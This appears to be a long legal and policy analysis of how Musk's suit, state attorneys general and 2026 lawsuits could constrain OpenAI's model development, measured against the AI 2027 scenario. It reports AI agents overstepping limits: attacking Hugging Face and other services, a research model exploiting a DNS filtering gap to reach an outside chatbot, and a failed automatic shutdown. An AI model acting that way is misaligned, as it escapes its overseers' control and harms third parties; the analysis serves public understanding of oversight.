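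The change also gave Musk only part of what he wanted. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept control and about 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft received 27 percent. Seven months later, Musk was still asking the court to undo the change.

There is little evidence that the suit hurt OpenAI's fundraising. The company was reportedly valued at $500 billion in January 2026, as the trial approached, and at $852 billion in May, during the trial. Investors might have paid more without the suit, but nobody can observe that. Goldman wrote that the verdict could clear the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public, so the case may have delayed that sale, though this is an inference from the order of events.

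OpenAI has said from the start that Musk is using the case to hurt a competitor. Its lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and the company countersued, accusing Musk of a long campaign of harassment. Good evidence suggests that competition mattered to Musk. He founded xAI in 2023, made it a plaintiff, and asked for an order to help it raise money. In February 2025, while his request for an injunction was pending, he led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets, which Gonzalez Rogers observed undermined his claim of irreparable harm. But his emails objecting to a for-profit OpenAI date from 2017, long before xAI existed, and before the trial he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit. A self-interested plaintiff can still have a valid claim, and most people with the money and inside knowledge to sue a frontier developer will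 have interests of their own.

The injunction was the suit's best chance to slow OpenAI down. If Gonzalez Rogers had frozen the conversion in March 2025 and everything else had happened on the same dates, the freeze would have lasted 440 days, until the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Investors who had put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not convert within two years, so it would have had about five months left to do so. OpenAI could have kept training models during the freeze if it could still raise the money.

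## What did the Delaware and California attorneys general obtain from OpenAI?

While Musk waited for his trial, Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California negotiated with OpenAI over the same restructuring. They never sued to stop it, but they obtained written commitments about who controls the company and who can halt the release of a model. About nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, which gave both offices a reason to use those commitments.

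### Why two states had a say

OpenAI has been a Delaware nonprofit corporation since 2015 and has its headquarters in California. A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for misusing its money, so American states leave much of that enforcement to the attorney general. California's attorney general is the main supervisor of charitable trusts under a state law cited in the California Department of Justice's (2025) memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The law also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

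Jennings did not face the standing problem that stops many private plaintiffs, because her job was to represent everybody. Musk had to prove that a donor's emails had created a charitable trust, but the two offices could start from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that sets out its purpose.

States rarely use this power on such a scale. A spokesperson for Jennings said that such intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. Neither attorney general's office would have this power over a developer that started as an ordinary business.

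### Why OpenAI bargained

Investors had tied their money to OpenAI's restructuring, so the company was in a weaker position to fight the attorneys general than one whose business can carry on during a years-long dispute. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an analysis in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, describes aggressive deadlines on investments of tens of billions of dollars. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, approved its last $22.5 billion only around the time the two states gave their consent.

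An attorney general in this situation doesn't need a strong case to win concessions. Suppose a state lawsuit had a one-in-four chance of delaying the deal so long that SoftBank withheld its $22.5 billion. OpenAI's expected loss would be about $5.6 billion in funding, even if it was confident of winning the suit. Agreeing to leave a safety committee under the nonprofit would be a much smaller loss.

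In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). According to Obsolete, the company also wrote to Bonta that its nonprofit governance had kept many potential investors away. This was an argument for approval, but it also showed Bonta how much OpenAI needed the deal and how a delay would hurt it.

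OpenAI also put pressure on the attorneys general. Its executives had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California if it did not get its way, though Sam Altman later said he had assured Bonta that it would not leave if sued. The memorandum reflects the worry about losing OpenAI. It opens with praise for the jobs the company has created, and its first term is a promise to keep the company's headquarters in the state. Both attorneys general are elected, and Obsolete concludes that the outcome was more a political question than a legal one. Its legal sources thought the law allowed OpenAI to restructure only if it proved that doing so would advance the charity's mission.

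### From the first plan to the October 2025 terms

Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to take its business out of the nonprofit's control. Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. California appears to have begun its own investigation that spring, since the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of work. Bonta stayed out of Musk's parallel suit. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reported that he asked the judge in early 2025 to dismiss him from it.

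On May 5, 2025, 208 days after Jennings opened the review, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. Her office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also said the company made several changes as a result of the talks. The agreement between these accounts is useful, even though each side had reasons to describe the talks as productive.

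The details took almost six more months. During that time, the two officials also raised child and teenage safety, which had little to do with corporate structure. The Associated Press' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reports that on September 5, after meeting OpenAI's lawyers in Delaware, they warned the company of "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for these users. They wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that obligation. On October 27, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress.

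California's memorandum has the same date. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, 384 days after her review began, and OpenAI completed the restructuring immediately. The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

The attorneys general also made a concession by letting OpenAI remove its caps on investors' profits. Since 2019, any profits above the caps had been due to go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit instead received shares worth about $130 billion, which could prove less valuable than the profits it gave up if OpenAI grows as large as its founders once predicted.

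### What OpenAI promised

The table lists the main terms and what an attorney general could do with each in an emergency. "The company" means OpenAI Group. The times are estimates based on the terms' wording and how fast courts usually act.

| Term | What an attorney general could do | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Sue if there is evidence that directors put money first | Months, because the state would need proof of their motives |
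| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including a halt to a release | Urge the committee to act, or sue if the company defies it | Hours or days if the committee agrees; days to weeks for an emergency order |
| The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors | Urge the nonprofit's board to replace them | As fast as the board is willing to vote |
| The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes in governance | Examine the change and ask a judge to block it | Within the 21 days, before the change happens |
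| Senior executives meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and more often as needed; members of a nonprofit board committee meet it twice a year | Call an extra meeting and ask questions | Days, if OpenAI cooperates |

Both states secured the terms on directors and the committee. The 21-day period and the regular meetings come from California's memorandum, while Delaware lists only "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance".

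The committee's power to halt a release is the most useful of these in a crisis because it does not require a judge. It applies even when a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. He should therefore see any safety memo that reaches them.

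Halting a release would not have stopped Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, however, because OpenBrain used it only inside the company. It is debatable whether OpenAI's committee could forbid such internal use. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", and OpenAI promised a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. A state's lawyers could argue that a risky training run is one of those actions. OpenAI could reply that the committee may require measures "up to and including" halting a release, and that halting research would exceed that limit.

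Neither attorney general can give the committee orders. An attorney general who learned of a memo like the one about Agent-4 would have to persuade the committee's members or go to court, and the speed of a lawsuit would depend on what had gone wrong. If OpenAI had released a model after the committee refused to allow it, the state could show that the company had broken a written promise and ask a judge to forbid one specific act. A judge might well grant a temporary restraining order in days. OpenAI has also agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court will hear disputes over California's memorandum, which leaves it less room to argue about where the case belongs.

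The state would find it much harder to challenge a committee that had read the memo and decided to let the model run. Judges rarely overrule directors who have considered the evidence and have nothing personal to gain. The state would need internal documents showing that the members ignored the mission or acted in bad faith, and OpenAI could contest each request for them.

The rule that directors may consider only the mission also leaves them room to defend a dangerous project. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. A director could not argue that the company needs the revenue, but could argue that humanity would be worse off if OpenAI stopped and a less careful rival built the technology first. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to shelve Agent-4 for a similar reason, and OpenAI's rule would not have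 forbidden them to keep using it.

The 21-day notice requirement fits a court's timetable better than any other term, because three weeks is enough time in many courts to prepare a motion and get a temporary restraining order. OpenAI must give notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not count if it leaves out important facts. California can hire experts to review the deal at the nonprofit's expense. This requirement would help against a chief executive who tried to take the company away from the nonprofit, but OpenAI could start a dangerous training run without giving notice.

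The memorandum sets no fine for breaking these promises. But California made its consent depend on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told it, and it reserved all its rights. In an extreme case, Bonta could argue that OpenAI obtained that consent with false information and challenge the restructuring itself. That would mean unwinding a company in which many people had since invested, the difficulty Musk's lawyers warned about in 2024. A state would probably hesitate to ask for this, and a judge would probably hesitate to grant it.

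### Is the nonprofit's control real?

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* quotes him comparing the new foundation to a corporate foundation that serves its parent company. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* had argued that if the nonprofit no longer served its purpose, California law required it to dissolve and the value of its assets to go to another charity.

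Weissman's claim about the past is slightly too strong, because the nonprofit's board used its powers forcefully when it fired Altman in November 2023. But he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The episode still supports Weissman's broader point, since the board had the legal power to fire him but could not make its decision last.

The critics' best evidence is that the two boards had the same members, except for Kolter, at the time of the deal. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the Not For Private Gain coalition's letters, told Obsolete that this greatly weakens the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors. Most members of the nonprofit's board would have to decide whether to dismiss themselves. The company's board also judges whether its own members are independent.

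OpenAI had promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still also sat on the company's board.

The critics also doubt that the safety committee has the time and staff to do its job. *OpenAI Report Card* treats adequate staffing as a requirement of California's memorandum, but none of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs requires it. In the closest provision, the company promises to lend employees to the nonprofit and give it access to models and research, free of charge, when the nonprofit reasonably needs them. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore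 get help if the board wanted it to, so the overlap between the boards is a problem here too.

There is a decent case that the terms have force anyway. Todor Markov, another former employee, told Obsolete that the result was better than he expected. The nonprofit's directors owe a legal duty to the mission even if they also sit on the company's board, and the attorneys general can enforce that duty. Hedley saw "silver linings" in the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt a release. Unlike Musk, who had only emails, the state would also have a signed list of promises to rely on in a dispute.

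Not For Private Gain took a similar view in November 2025, writing that how OpenAI carried out the agreement could matter more than the legal result. It listed five indicators to watch over the following year and quoted Jennings saying her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The critics seem right that the nonprofit is unlikely to stop a profitable project on its own initiative, because nine directors sit on both boards. But the terms still seem to have some value, because a state could take a clear breach to court whatever the directors thought.

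### What the two offices did after the 2026 incidents

The first serious occasion to use the agreement came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A duty to keep the attorneys general informed could not have led to an earlier warning, because OpenAI had nothing to report until then.

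The official response took months:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI announces the incident | |
| September | California opens an investigation | 42 to 71 |
| October 1 | California announces a subpoena | 72 |
| November 2 | Press report that Delaware has served a subpoena | 104 |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | 118 |

*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) gives the dates of California's investigation, and *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports the Delaware subpoena. If a state had taken 118 days to sue after a leak on October 1 in *AI 2027*, it would have filed on January 27, 2028, almost four weeks after the point of no return. An attorney general who already believed that a catastrophe was close would presumably move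 faster. But the two offices had studied OpenAI for more than a year before the attack and still did not sue quickly.

Neither office appears to have gone to court to enforce the 2025 terms. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the business, but it relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. Its opening paragraphs describe misleading safety claims and badly contained tests, and do not mention the memorandum. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users.

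Bonta may have preferred other laws because of the memorandum's wording. Its clearest power concerns releases, but the agents escaped during testing. Consumer law also offers civil penalties, which the memorandum does not. California gave up nothing by using consumer law, since the state had reserved its other rights and could still bring a claim based on the agreement.

The dispute over information reflects worse on the 2025 terms. OpenAI had promised to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" before their regular meetings, but the California Department of Justice alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The department also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to describe all the incidents in detail. OpenAI spokesperson Drew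 Pusateri told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical reports. If California's account is right, a year of scheduled meetings had not given the state a reliable way to find out about accidents. Both offices already had the power to issue subpoenas, a stronger tool, before they signed anything.

In August, after the attack, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee had any part in that decision. If the committee had ordered the slowdown, this would be the best evidence so far that the 2025 structure works. But the company had other reasons to be careful, including a letter from several states that month and its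 plan to go public.

The planned share sale could restore some of the attorneys general's bargaining power, because OpenAI would again need to close a deal and buyers may want California's lawsuit settled first. However, OpenAI may not have to give California 21 days' notice of the sale if the nonprofit stays in control.

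## Can lawsuits by states and nonprofits stop a company training new models?

By mid-November 2026, Florida, several other states and a group of nonprofits had all asked courts to restrict the development of new AI models. Florida's request had been pending for 46 days. OpenAI had paused training twice without a court order, each time after one of its models got out of a test or training environment.

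### Florida's complaint and the detour to federal court

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued Sam Altman and five OpenAI entities on June 1 in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, including negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. Most of the alleged harm comes from people using ChatGPT. It says ChatGPT helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide, and that OpenAI collected children's data without their parents' consent.

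The state's lawyers mention catastrophic risk in one sentence of the defective-design claim, where they allege that OpenAI and Altman knew ChatGPT could cause harm up to "the extinction of humanity" and released it anyway. The next paragraph begins "More immediately" and returns to suicide, violence and addicted teenagers.

In June Florida asked the court for permanent orders barring OpenAI from making misleading safety claims and collecting young children's data, along with damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. It did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing anything. The penalties alone would probably not change a training plan. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of the state's ChatGPT users are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the penalties could reach $200 million, about 0.02 percent of the $850 billion valuation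 of OpenAI given in the complaint. A court could count more violations, but an injunction would still be a bigger threat to the company.

OpenAI moved the case to the federal court in Fort Pierce, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. According to the local public radio station WQCS (*OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*), OpenAI argued that the case was federal because Florida had accused it of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal statute, as one example of unfair conduct under state law. Florida's lawyers had expected this argument and disclaimed every federal claim in the complaint.

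On July 10, Florida asked the federal court to send its suit against OpenAI back to state court and to award the state its legal costs. Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt to delay the case, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's. The federal judge sent the case back, Mealey's reported on September 10 in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The judge held that a state consumer claim does not become federal just because it refers to a federal law. The judge also rejected OpenAI's fallback argument of complete preemption, under which a few federal statutes replace state law so thoroughly that any claim in their field counts as federal.

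The case was therefore back in the court where it started about 101 days after Florida filed it, and the parties had spent at least two of those months arguing over which court should hear it. In *AI 2027*, two months could be all the time between the committee's vote and the point of no return. The delay did Florida little harm because it had not yet asked for anything urgent. A state that needed an emergency order could reduce the risk of such a delay by leaving federal statutes out of its complaint. Florida could probably have done so, since most of its claims don't concern children's privacy.

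### What Florida asked for in September

On September 28 Uthmeier filed a motion for a temporary injunction that went far beyond the June complaint. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the motion asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to make it keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. OpenAI would also have to stop calling the product safe or reliable, giving the chatbot a human manner (including its use of "I"), and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the motion covers Altman personally as well as the company.

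Much of the new evidence came from incidents involving OpenAI over the summer. Florida cited the attack on Hugging Face, another on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's entry into an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, notes that some of these incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge. This evidence is much closer to takeover scenarios than anything in the complaint because it involves agents acting outside their developer's control.

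Florida also used OpenAI's own warnings against it. Altman had publicly supported a slowdown, so the state's lawyers wrote that he and OpenAI had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus asked his crew to do so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Uthmeier said in a video that Altman could join the request if he meant what he had said.

A company's own calls for a slowdown give plaintiffs an argument with some legal force. When the judge compares the hardships on each side, the company will find it awkward to claim that a slowdown would be ruinous. The hearsay rule, which keeps many second-hand statements out of court, doesn't stop a plaintiff from using a defendant's own words.

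But Altman had not asked for this particular restraint. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted rules "that apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). A company can consistently support limits on the whole industry and object to being the only one bound by them. Florida also still has to show that it can probably prove OpenAI broke the state's consumer law, and an admission that AI is dangerous does not establish that.

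The order on new models has three other weaknesses:

- **It does not match the claims.** Florida sued over how OpenAI markets and designs ChatGPT, not over how it trains new models. Florida would do better to rely on its nuisance claim, in which it asked the court to "halt the threat of future harm", or to amend the complaint to cover the escaped agents.
- **It reaches well beyond Florida.** The state bases the court's power over OpenAI on ChatGPT's millions of users there. A model still in training has no users in Florida or anywhere else. A court that has power over a company can order it to act in other states, but OpenAI would surely object to a county judge setting its research policy for the whole country.
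- **It is vague.** An injunction has to describe what it forbids clearly enough for the defendant to obey. "Independent safety guardrails" could mean an outside audit, a shutdown system that somebody else controls, or a veto. Downing (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, describes the request as one for third-party approval, which raises the question of which third party, and what standard it would apply.

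A narrower request would avoid most of these problems. For example, Florida could ask the judge to bar OpenAI from training or testing its most capable models with internet access. That order would be easy to understand and would address the accidents that have already happened. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for training, so it would have difficulty arguing that the order is a serious burden. Florida would still gain something, because OpenAI would then risk contempt if it dropped the rule.

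Claims Journal, citing court records, reported that the motion was still pending on November 13. That wait is not unusual, but if a state had filed a similar motion on the day of the leak in *AI 2027* and waited as long, the committee would have voted before the court ruled.

### Why OpenAI paused training

OpenAI paused training its most capable models at least three days before Florida filed its motion. Wheatley (2026), in *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*, quotes Pusateri as saying on September 28, "On Friday, we announced we've paused training our most capable models". That Friday was September 25. Downing's headline also puts the pause in the week before the motion. Claims Journal, which carried a Reuters story, wrote that "after Florida's filing" Pusateri said the company had paused. This could give the impression that the motion came first,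 but the phrase refers to when he made the statement, not when training stopped.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | In Florida's case |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | | Complaint filed |
| July 10 | | Florida asks for the case to return to state court |
| July 21 | Announces the attack on Hugging Face | |
| August 18 | Press reports a two-week pause in some training | |
| September 10 | | Press reports the return to state court |
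| September 20 | A research model escapes from a restricted training environment | |
| September 25 | Announces a second pause | |
| September 28 | Cancels the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Motion for a temporary injunction |
| October 1 | Resumes training, according to one report | |
| October 23 | Announces that it has resumed | |
| November 13 | | Motion still pending |

OpenAI linked the pause to the escape on September 20. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network locations. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then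 failed, and staff ended the run manually only about two and a half hours later.

The pause covered training, evaluations and the use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as other problems emerged (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also decided to abandon the training run that had produced the escaped model and start another.

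The July attack had led to a similar pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face and four other services. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, stayed on hold after that.

The motion cannot have caused a pause that OpenAI announced three days earlier, unless the company knew the motion was coming, which none of these reports suggests. The June complaint is a more plausible influence, but a weak one, because it was about ChatGPT's users rather than training and was stalled in federal court during the first pause. Both pauses followed serious escapes, which explain the timing much better. Investigations, the states' letter in August and the planned share sale may have made OpenAI more cautious. Florida's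 suit was part of that general pressure, but nobody has produced evidence that it was decisive.

OpenAI also resumed training while Florida's motion was pending. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the company's October 23 announcement that it had tightened security and barred internet access while training its most advanced models. The Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, in *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, dates the restart to October 1. That date is a little doubtful because the same report puts the escape on September 2 rather than September 20. The pause lasted six days if Wallstreetcn is right, and four weeks at most.

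OpenAI restarted training while the request for an injunction was still unresolved. It may not have expected a quick ruling, or it may have judged that the new safeguards were good enough and that the motion would fail.

The restart is also the best argument for the order Florida wanted, because OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were adequate. On October 22, according to Wallstreetcn, two outside safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. If training resumed on October 1, it had been running for three weeks by then. OpenAI may have known about the flaws earlier and fixed them, but Florida's order would have required someone outside the company to be satisfied with the safeguards before the restart.

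The two pauses also weaken the objection that a halt would gravely harm a developer. OpenAI has stopped twice in three months, abandoned one run altogether, and remained in business. A judge might conclude that a pause of a few weeks is bearable. A halt with no end date could do more harm, especially if rivals kept going.

### Eight more states, and all five developers at once

On October 14, eight other states sued OpenAI in courts around the country. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. On November 12, three nonprofits and other plaintiffs filed *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* against five developers in San Francisco. The table lists the orders about new models that each group wants, with details from Claims Journal.

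| Plaintiffs | Defendants | Order sought on new models | First public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | No development without independent safety guardrails | Training already paused; rules should cover the whole industry |
| Eight states | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values | OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment |
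| Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and others | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division | No further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | Meta declined to comment; the others did not respond immediately |

The eight states' request comes closest to addressing the danger in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain loses control because it uses each model to build the next. If a judge had barred OpenBrain from developing self-improving models in early 2027, the scenario could not have happened as written.

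Its condition is much harder to meet than Florida's. A company can hire an outside auditor, but nobody knows how to guarantee that an advanced model shares human values. Read strictly, the order would be a ban until researchers solve that problem. A judge who wanted something more workable might require particular tests, which a sufficiently deceptive model could pass. The parties would also fight over the word "self-improving", since developers already use AI models to write code and run experiments for newer models.

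The states would have to explain what training new models has to do with teenagers and self-harm. They could argue that a company unable to make its chatbot behave safely with a troubled 15-year-old should not let models design their own successors. Many people would find that reasonable, but a judge who has just heard evidence about conversations with teenagers would find it much easier to order age checks than to stop the training.

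Suing in several courts gives the states more than one chance to restrict training, since an injunction from any one court could bind OpenAI everywhere. It also lets them try different arguments, and OpenAI cannot easily combine cases that belong in different states' courts. But judges may disagree. If seven refused to restrict training, the eighth would probably hesitate to do so, and an appeals court would have seven opinions giving reasons against it.

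The nonprofits answer OpenAI's complaint about being singled out by suing its main American rivals too. This matters for safety as well as fairness, because if a court stopped only the leading developer, the next company could catch up in a few months and run the same risks. With five defendants, a plaintiff can argue that no American competitor would gain much from the halt, although Chinese developers would, as the defendants will certainly point out.

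The plaintiffs' claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. They object in the complaint that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". This is a fair moral argument but less useful in court, where a judge may still think the decision belongs to legislators.

The nonprofits' case is much broader than either of the states' requests and is probably the least likely to succeed in full. It would stop safe projects along with dangerous ones, and it treats five companies alike despite their different records. TechSpot reported that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from a test environment and hacked three organizations. The plaintiffs would need comparable evidence against each defendant. Otherwise, a judge might raise the same objection that blocked the first ban on deepwater drilling after the Gulf oil spill.

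Moving the case to federal court would not help the defendants much. Even if they found a ground for removal, a federal judge who decided that the nonprofits lacked standing would normally have to send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it. Defendants in California have 30 days to answer a complaint after they receive it, so their legal arguments were not due before December 12.

### The suit against slowing down

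Developers also face legal trouble over slowing down. In September Altman backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development so that safeguards could catch up. TechSpot reported that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit alleging that developers illegally agreed to slow down.

The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down by itself for any reason, but if it agrees with its rivals that they will all slow down, customers may wait longer for better products and pay more for the old ones. When competitors agree to limit output, judges usually condemn the agreement without a detailed inquiry into its effects.

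Good intentions are a weak defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its engineers to compete on price before a client had chosen one of them. It argued that competition would lead to cheap, badly designed structures that endangered the public. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and that companies that disagree about their own industry should ask Congress for an exemption. It did not decide whether the safety argument was true. A group of AI developers who argued that racing each other was dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

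Antitrust penalties are severe enough to worry a company that thinks it would probably win. A company can be fined up to $100 million, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose five developers agreed to pause for six months and a court found that the pause had cost customers $2 billion (an invented figure). The damages would be $6 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the five, which could not make the others pay their share. A cautious lawyer would tell a chief executive not even to discuss a pause with a competitor.

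The suit over the alleged slowdown still looks weak on the public facts. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff in federal court has needed facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behavior by rivals. Altman and Amodei called for a slowdown in public. OpenAI paused twice, each time after its own models escaped, and resumed work without waiting for anyone else. The companies can also legally ask the government together to impose a slowdown, because antitrust law does not punish lobbying. The suit would look much stronger if private messages showed executives trading promises about training schedules.

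A weak suit can still discourage cooperation between rival companies, because defending one is expensive and exposes internal messages. This effect is probably strongest in an emergency, when executives would have to decide within days whether to call their rivals. A company that does not want to pause can also use the risk of a suit as a respectable excuse.

Developers can reduce the antitrust risk by agreeing on narrower safety measures, such as sharing reports of escapes or keeping dangerous tests offline, which restrict competition much less than a pause. They can also ask the Justice Department for a letter saying whether it would challenge a plan, although the letter would not stop private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act, which the President uses in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants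 a defense against antitrust suits. That route depends on the White House, and Condon reported that Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

A court order could solve the same antitrust problem without the White House, because a company that stops training under a judge's order is not making an agreement with its rivals. If the nonprofits won their injunction, five developers would pause together, which they could not arrange among themselves without antitrust risk. The protection would be weaker if the companies negotiated a joint settlement, since antitrust law can apply to settlements between competitors. Uthmeier's offer to Altman carries less of this risk, because OpenAI could accept an order in Florida without consulting anyone. But OpenAI would then have to stop while Anthropic, Google and the others carried on, and Pusateri's reply suggests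 that it will not agree to that.

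## What does litigation reveal about decisions inside AI companies?

A plaintiff can lose a case and still make a company's private records public. The jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, but his suit had already made public one co-founder's journal, another's confidential memo, and sworn testimony from former directors and executives. The first of these became public about 15 months after he sued in federal court. The race ending of *AI 2027* leaves three to four months between the first strong evidence and the point of no return, so it matters how quickly such material comes out and whether anyone can get it sooner.

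### How discovery works

In federal court, discovery normally starts after the plaintiff has filed a complaint and the two sides' lawyers have met to plan it. Each side can then send the other written requests for documents, and the recipient has 30 days to respond. The material must be relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the case, which means a judge weighs its likely value against the burden of producing it. An evasive or incomplete answer from a company counts as no answer under the rules, and the other side can ask the judge to compel a proper one.

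Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before trial, in a recorded session called a deposition. Each witness normally has to answer questions for up to seven hours.

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide a failed safety test by emailing the results to its lawyers. But if the lawyers commission an investigation of the failure, the resulting report may well be privileged.

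Most of what a company hands over stays out of public view. A protective order limits who may read it, sometimes to the other side's outside lawyers. The public usually sees a document only if someone attaches it to a motion or shows it to a jury. Even then, the company can ask the judge to seal it. In federal courts in the western states, a company generally needs compelling reasons to seal evidence attached to a motion about the merits.

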